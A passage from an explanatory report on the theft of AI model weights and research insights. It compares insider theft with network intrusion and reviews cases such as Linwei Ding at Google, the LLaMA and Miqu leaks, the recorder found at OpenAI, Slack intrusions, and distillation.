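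Insiders' share of the risk has quadrupled, but the company is much safer because the combined risk has fallen from 12 to 3 percent. If the same measures had also cut the chance of insider theft to 0.5 percent, insiders' share would be only 33 percent. Output limits and copy-resistant interfaces work against both insiders and intruders, so companies that adopt them may see a smaller shift toward insider theft than companies that only strengthen their defenses against break-ins.

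At well-defended companies, a state may need an employee to help its hackers into an isolated network. Such thefts would count as network intrusions, like the one at the French engine maker, so statistics would understate how much insiders matter.

### What can leak in a conversation

Algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how behind AI models, are a better parallel to aircraft designs than model weights are. Like Boeing's know-how, they exist in people's heads as well as in code and documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write in a July 2026 RAND report that some of the most valuable insights are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

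Limits on outbound data do almost nothing to protect insights. At 3 kilobytes a page, 400 kilobytes is more than 130 pages, so a thief could send out a detailed description of a training method in less than an hour even under the strictest limit in the table. Weights at a well-run company never leave the servers, but insights are also on laptops and in messages because employees need them for their work.

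A thief can use a stolen insight in one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve it. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. But a thief can't run an insight as he could a stolen model, and needs computing power, data and skilled researchers to benefit from it. This is similar to the Gillis' point that stolen designs help most when the thief is already close to building the weapon.

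The report lists 44 attack vectors. Six are new and specific to insights, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, reading over their shoulders, and approaching former employees. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted at a workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. Twenty experts took part in the study, so the ranking is informed opinion, not a count of thefts. Human intelligence also covers careless remarks, which are leaks but not insider theft, because the employee did not mean to pass anything on.

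Hackers can steal insights too, and probably more easily than weights. They may need access to only one researcher's mailbox, and the amount of data would be too small to set off an alarm. The report found that even amateurs could feasibly exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Insiders have the clearest advantage with insights that nobody has written down, or that are hard to apply without the person who developed them. If the code fully describes the method, a hacker who copies it gains as much as an employee who does.

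The main defense is to divide the knowledge so that few people or computers hold all of it. At the second of the report's five levels for insights, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. By the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, researchers face travel restrictions, and some may have to live on site. Companies would find such rules much harder to accept than an output limit on a server, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A company might therefore protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. According to the report, this could be reasonable if the company considers the weights the more likely target.

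## What have AI companies lost so far, and by which channel?

AI companies' known losses are mostly design secrets and internal discussions, which both insiders and hackers have stolen. By early December 2026, no company had publicly confirmed that an insider or hacker had stolen a leading model's weights for a foreign state, but the weights of a few less closely guarded models had leaked.

### The models that leaked

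In October 2022, hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing pictures. The company's source code and image model soon appeared online.

The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models leaked in March 2023. About a week after Meta began giving them to researchers who applied, an anonymous user posted a download link on the 4chan forum. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone who had obtained the files from one.

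In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model.

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks count as insider theft if the leakers had permission to hold the weights. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, and neither leak is known to have come from the developer's own staff.

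Two insider leaks out of three are very weak evidence about which channel is more dangerous. If each leak were equally likely to come from an insider or a hacker, insiders would still account for at least two out of three half the time. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the insiders' true share runs from about 9 to 99 percent. The leakers also released the weights publicly, which a spy would have no reason to do.

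Around October 1, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to five AI companies asking for data, and Reuters reported that few cases of stolen weights were known. The companies do not have to answer a letter from one member of Congress, and they can report only the thefts they have noticed.

### Linwei Ding's notes

The best-documented theft from an AI company was of confidential details about Google's chips and data centers, not model weights. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helped AI chips run efficiently, and the job gave him access to these details. He began copying them to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022. According to the original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he pasted material into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google monitored some file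 transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

Accounts of how much he took differ. According to the US Department of Justice, the first indictment refers to more than 500 files and the second to more than 1,000. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) calls these pages documents, and its headline calls them trade secrets, although prosecutors charged only seven categories of trade secrets.

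At 50 kilobytes a page, the rate used above for scans of Chung's papers, 2,000 pages are about 100 megabytes, or one ten-thousandth of a 1-terabyte model. Ding spread them over almost a year, at about eight pages per working day. He could easily have stayed under a limit on outbound data strict enough to protect weights.

The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They are more like aircraft drawings than model weights, because a rival would still need skilled engineers and a chip factory to use much of what they describe. Even so, according to *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), prosecutors argued that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

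### How Google caught Ding

At first, Google noticed only the last of Ding's uploads. On December 2, 2023, he uploaded more files to another personal account, and by December 8 a Google investigator was questioning him about it. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

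Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had pitched his own Chinese AI company to investors in Beijing the month before. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6, the day before his flight.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft. Google did both, but the credit is generous because the evidence had been in its records for more than a year. If Google had kept its logs for only 90 days, as many companies do, it would probably have lost the record of the main theft.

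### What the courts decided

A jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

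The judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, considered what Ding intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding told a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai that he would help China's computing infrastructure catch up, but he applied to the program in late 2023, after that period.

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the theft's seriousness. Federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses, so a range that low suggests the calculation included little or no financial loss. Chung, whose economic espionage convictions were upheld on appeal, received a sentence almost 16 times as long.

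Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five sanctioned entities.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China (2026). A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint says he was convicted of giving the material to China, which goes further than the evidence. He may not have needed to give it to anyone, because he ran a Chinese company himself and told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

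### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device, folded in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

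KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) includes security camera footage that it says shows Alfozan planting a device on October 5, five days after staff reportedly found the recorder. He may have returned to the room after that discovery, or one of the reported dates may be wrong.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. His lawyer stressed that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). On October 27, a grand jury also indicted him only for interception, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

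Prosecutors made more serious allegations in a November 23 filing. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were recorded at OpenAI in September, and many of those included discussions of "what may be trade secrets". He had apparently uploaded some to Dropbox, a file-sharing service. Prosecutors also said he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was recording.

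Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says that he has no special or covert ties to its government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, and prosecutors were due to ask a court on December 3 to send him back to jail.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is compatible with the November filing, since executives can reveal a great deal in a meeting without anyone accessing a server. A year of speech recordings would also take up far less space than a large model.

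If the allegations are true, the case is best classified as insider theft. OpenAI had not given Alfozan permission to hear the meetings, but he would have used his access to the office to plug in the device that recorded them, which a hacker abroad could not have done. The known recordings began in September, so OpenAI seems to have found the recorder within about a month, much sooner than Google found Ding's early uploads.

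### Who could see OpenAI's secrets?

The recorder did not surprise former employees. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described years of internal complaints about its security, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack.

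The code repository's complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A good search tool gives a newcomer some of the advantage that Chung had from decades at Rockwell and Boeing.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the weights. This is reassuring about weights but less so about insights, since some of the sensitive work may be outside those separate repositories. In August the company reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on improving security infrastructure.

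Access was wide at Google as well as at OpenAI. Ding's lawyer argued that thousands of Google employees could open the documents he took, and that Google had chosen "openness over security". According to the indictment, Google restricted them to employees whose work related to the subject. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company as large as Google could have thousands of employees doing such work.

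Researchers have reasons to share their work, and strict rules could slow them down or drive some of them to a rival. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

A hacker stole details of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in 2023, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI says the intruder got only into Slack channels that every employee could open. Wide internal access therefore made the intrusion more damaging, and it also makes insider theft easier.

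OpenAI did not announce that hack. The New York Times reported it in July 2024, more than a year after it happened, and wrote that OpenAI executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Security companies carried out two break-ins reported in 2026. In July three researchers at Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

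In late October a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data included business contact information and basic user account records. That statement neither confirms nor rules out the claim about model details.

None of these intruders is known to have reached any weights. But Hacktron's success shows that a small team with a commercially available model could get far into a leading AI company's systems. A state could assign many more people to the same task and would not report what it found.

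### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web.

In distillation, a rival collects answers that the model's owner sends out through its service for customers, while the weights stay on the owner's servers. The rival may be breaking the terms of service or using accounts opened under false names, but this is neither insider theft nor network intrusion, because the rival doesn't have an employee's access and hasn't broken into the network. Counting distillation as hacking would make network intrusion look like a much more common way of stealing models than the evidence shows.

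A million answers of 2 kilobytes each come to only 2 gigabytes, or 0.2 percent of a 1-terabyte model. Output limits on the servers that hold the weights would do little to stop customers from collecting these answers, because the answers leave through the public service. A company has to look for customers whose questions seem designed to train another model.

Distillation gives a rival a different model that has learned some of the original's abilities. The rival must supply its own computing power and engineers, and it can't easily learn from answers the original refuses to give. A thief with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. Distillation may therefore satisfy a company that wants a cheaper chatbot, but a military or intelligence service interested in hacking or weapons would find it a poorer substitute for the weights.

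### How much does silence prove?

The eight incidents described above divide evenly between the channels.

| Incident | Channel | What the thief took or reached |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Network intrusion | Weights and source code |
| Google (Linwei Ding), 2022–23 | Insider theft | Chip and supercomputer designs |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Probably insider theft | Weights |
| OpenAI's Slack, 2023 | Network intrusion | Details about GPT-4 |
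| Mistral's "Miqu", 2024 | Insider theft | Compressed weights |
| OpenAI (Hacktron), 2026 | Network intrusion | Internal systems and code |
| OpenAI (Alfozan), 2026 | Alleged insider theft | Recordings of meetings |
| Anthropic (Cathedral), 2026 | Network intrusion | Slack channels (claimed) and account records |

The even split means little, because other cases could be added. For example, companies have sued over employees who allegedly took confidential files to a rival, and McConnell mentions a second criminal case involving insiders at Google. It is more revealing that five of the eight incidents became public because someone posted the stolen files or announced the break-in, neither of which foreign spies would do.

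The defense cases also suggest that a few years without a known theft are weak evidence that none has happened. Chung delivered company material about 21 years before the FBI found him. AI weights have been an obvious target for a major state only since about 2023, so even an insider theft that takes the more typical one to five years to discover might still be secret.

The lack of public reports of theft is strong evidence of safety only if a theft would probably have become public by now. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that a foreign state had stolen a leading model's weights, and a 30 percent chance that the public would have heard about such a theft. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate only to about 15 percent. If the chance of the public hearing were 90 percent, the estimate should fall to about 2 percent. These percentages are invented, but 30 percent seems closer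 than 90 percent to the record in defense.

Companies may also know more than they have disclosed. Those listed on American stock exchanges must generally report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning stock market listings in late 2026, when news of a major theft would have been especially costly.

A lack of reported thefts is better evidence that no buyer has offered a stolen model to the public than that no buyer is using one in secret. Users noticed Miqu's resemblance to Mistral's models within days, and a company can hide a watermark in a model to help identify copies. If an intelligence service ran stolen weights on its own computers, outsiders would not see the model's answers and could not compare them with the original's.
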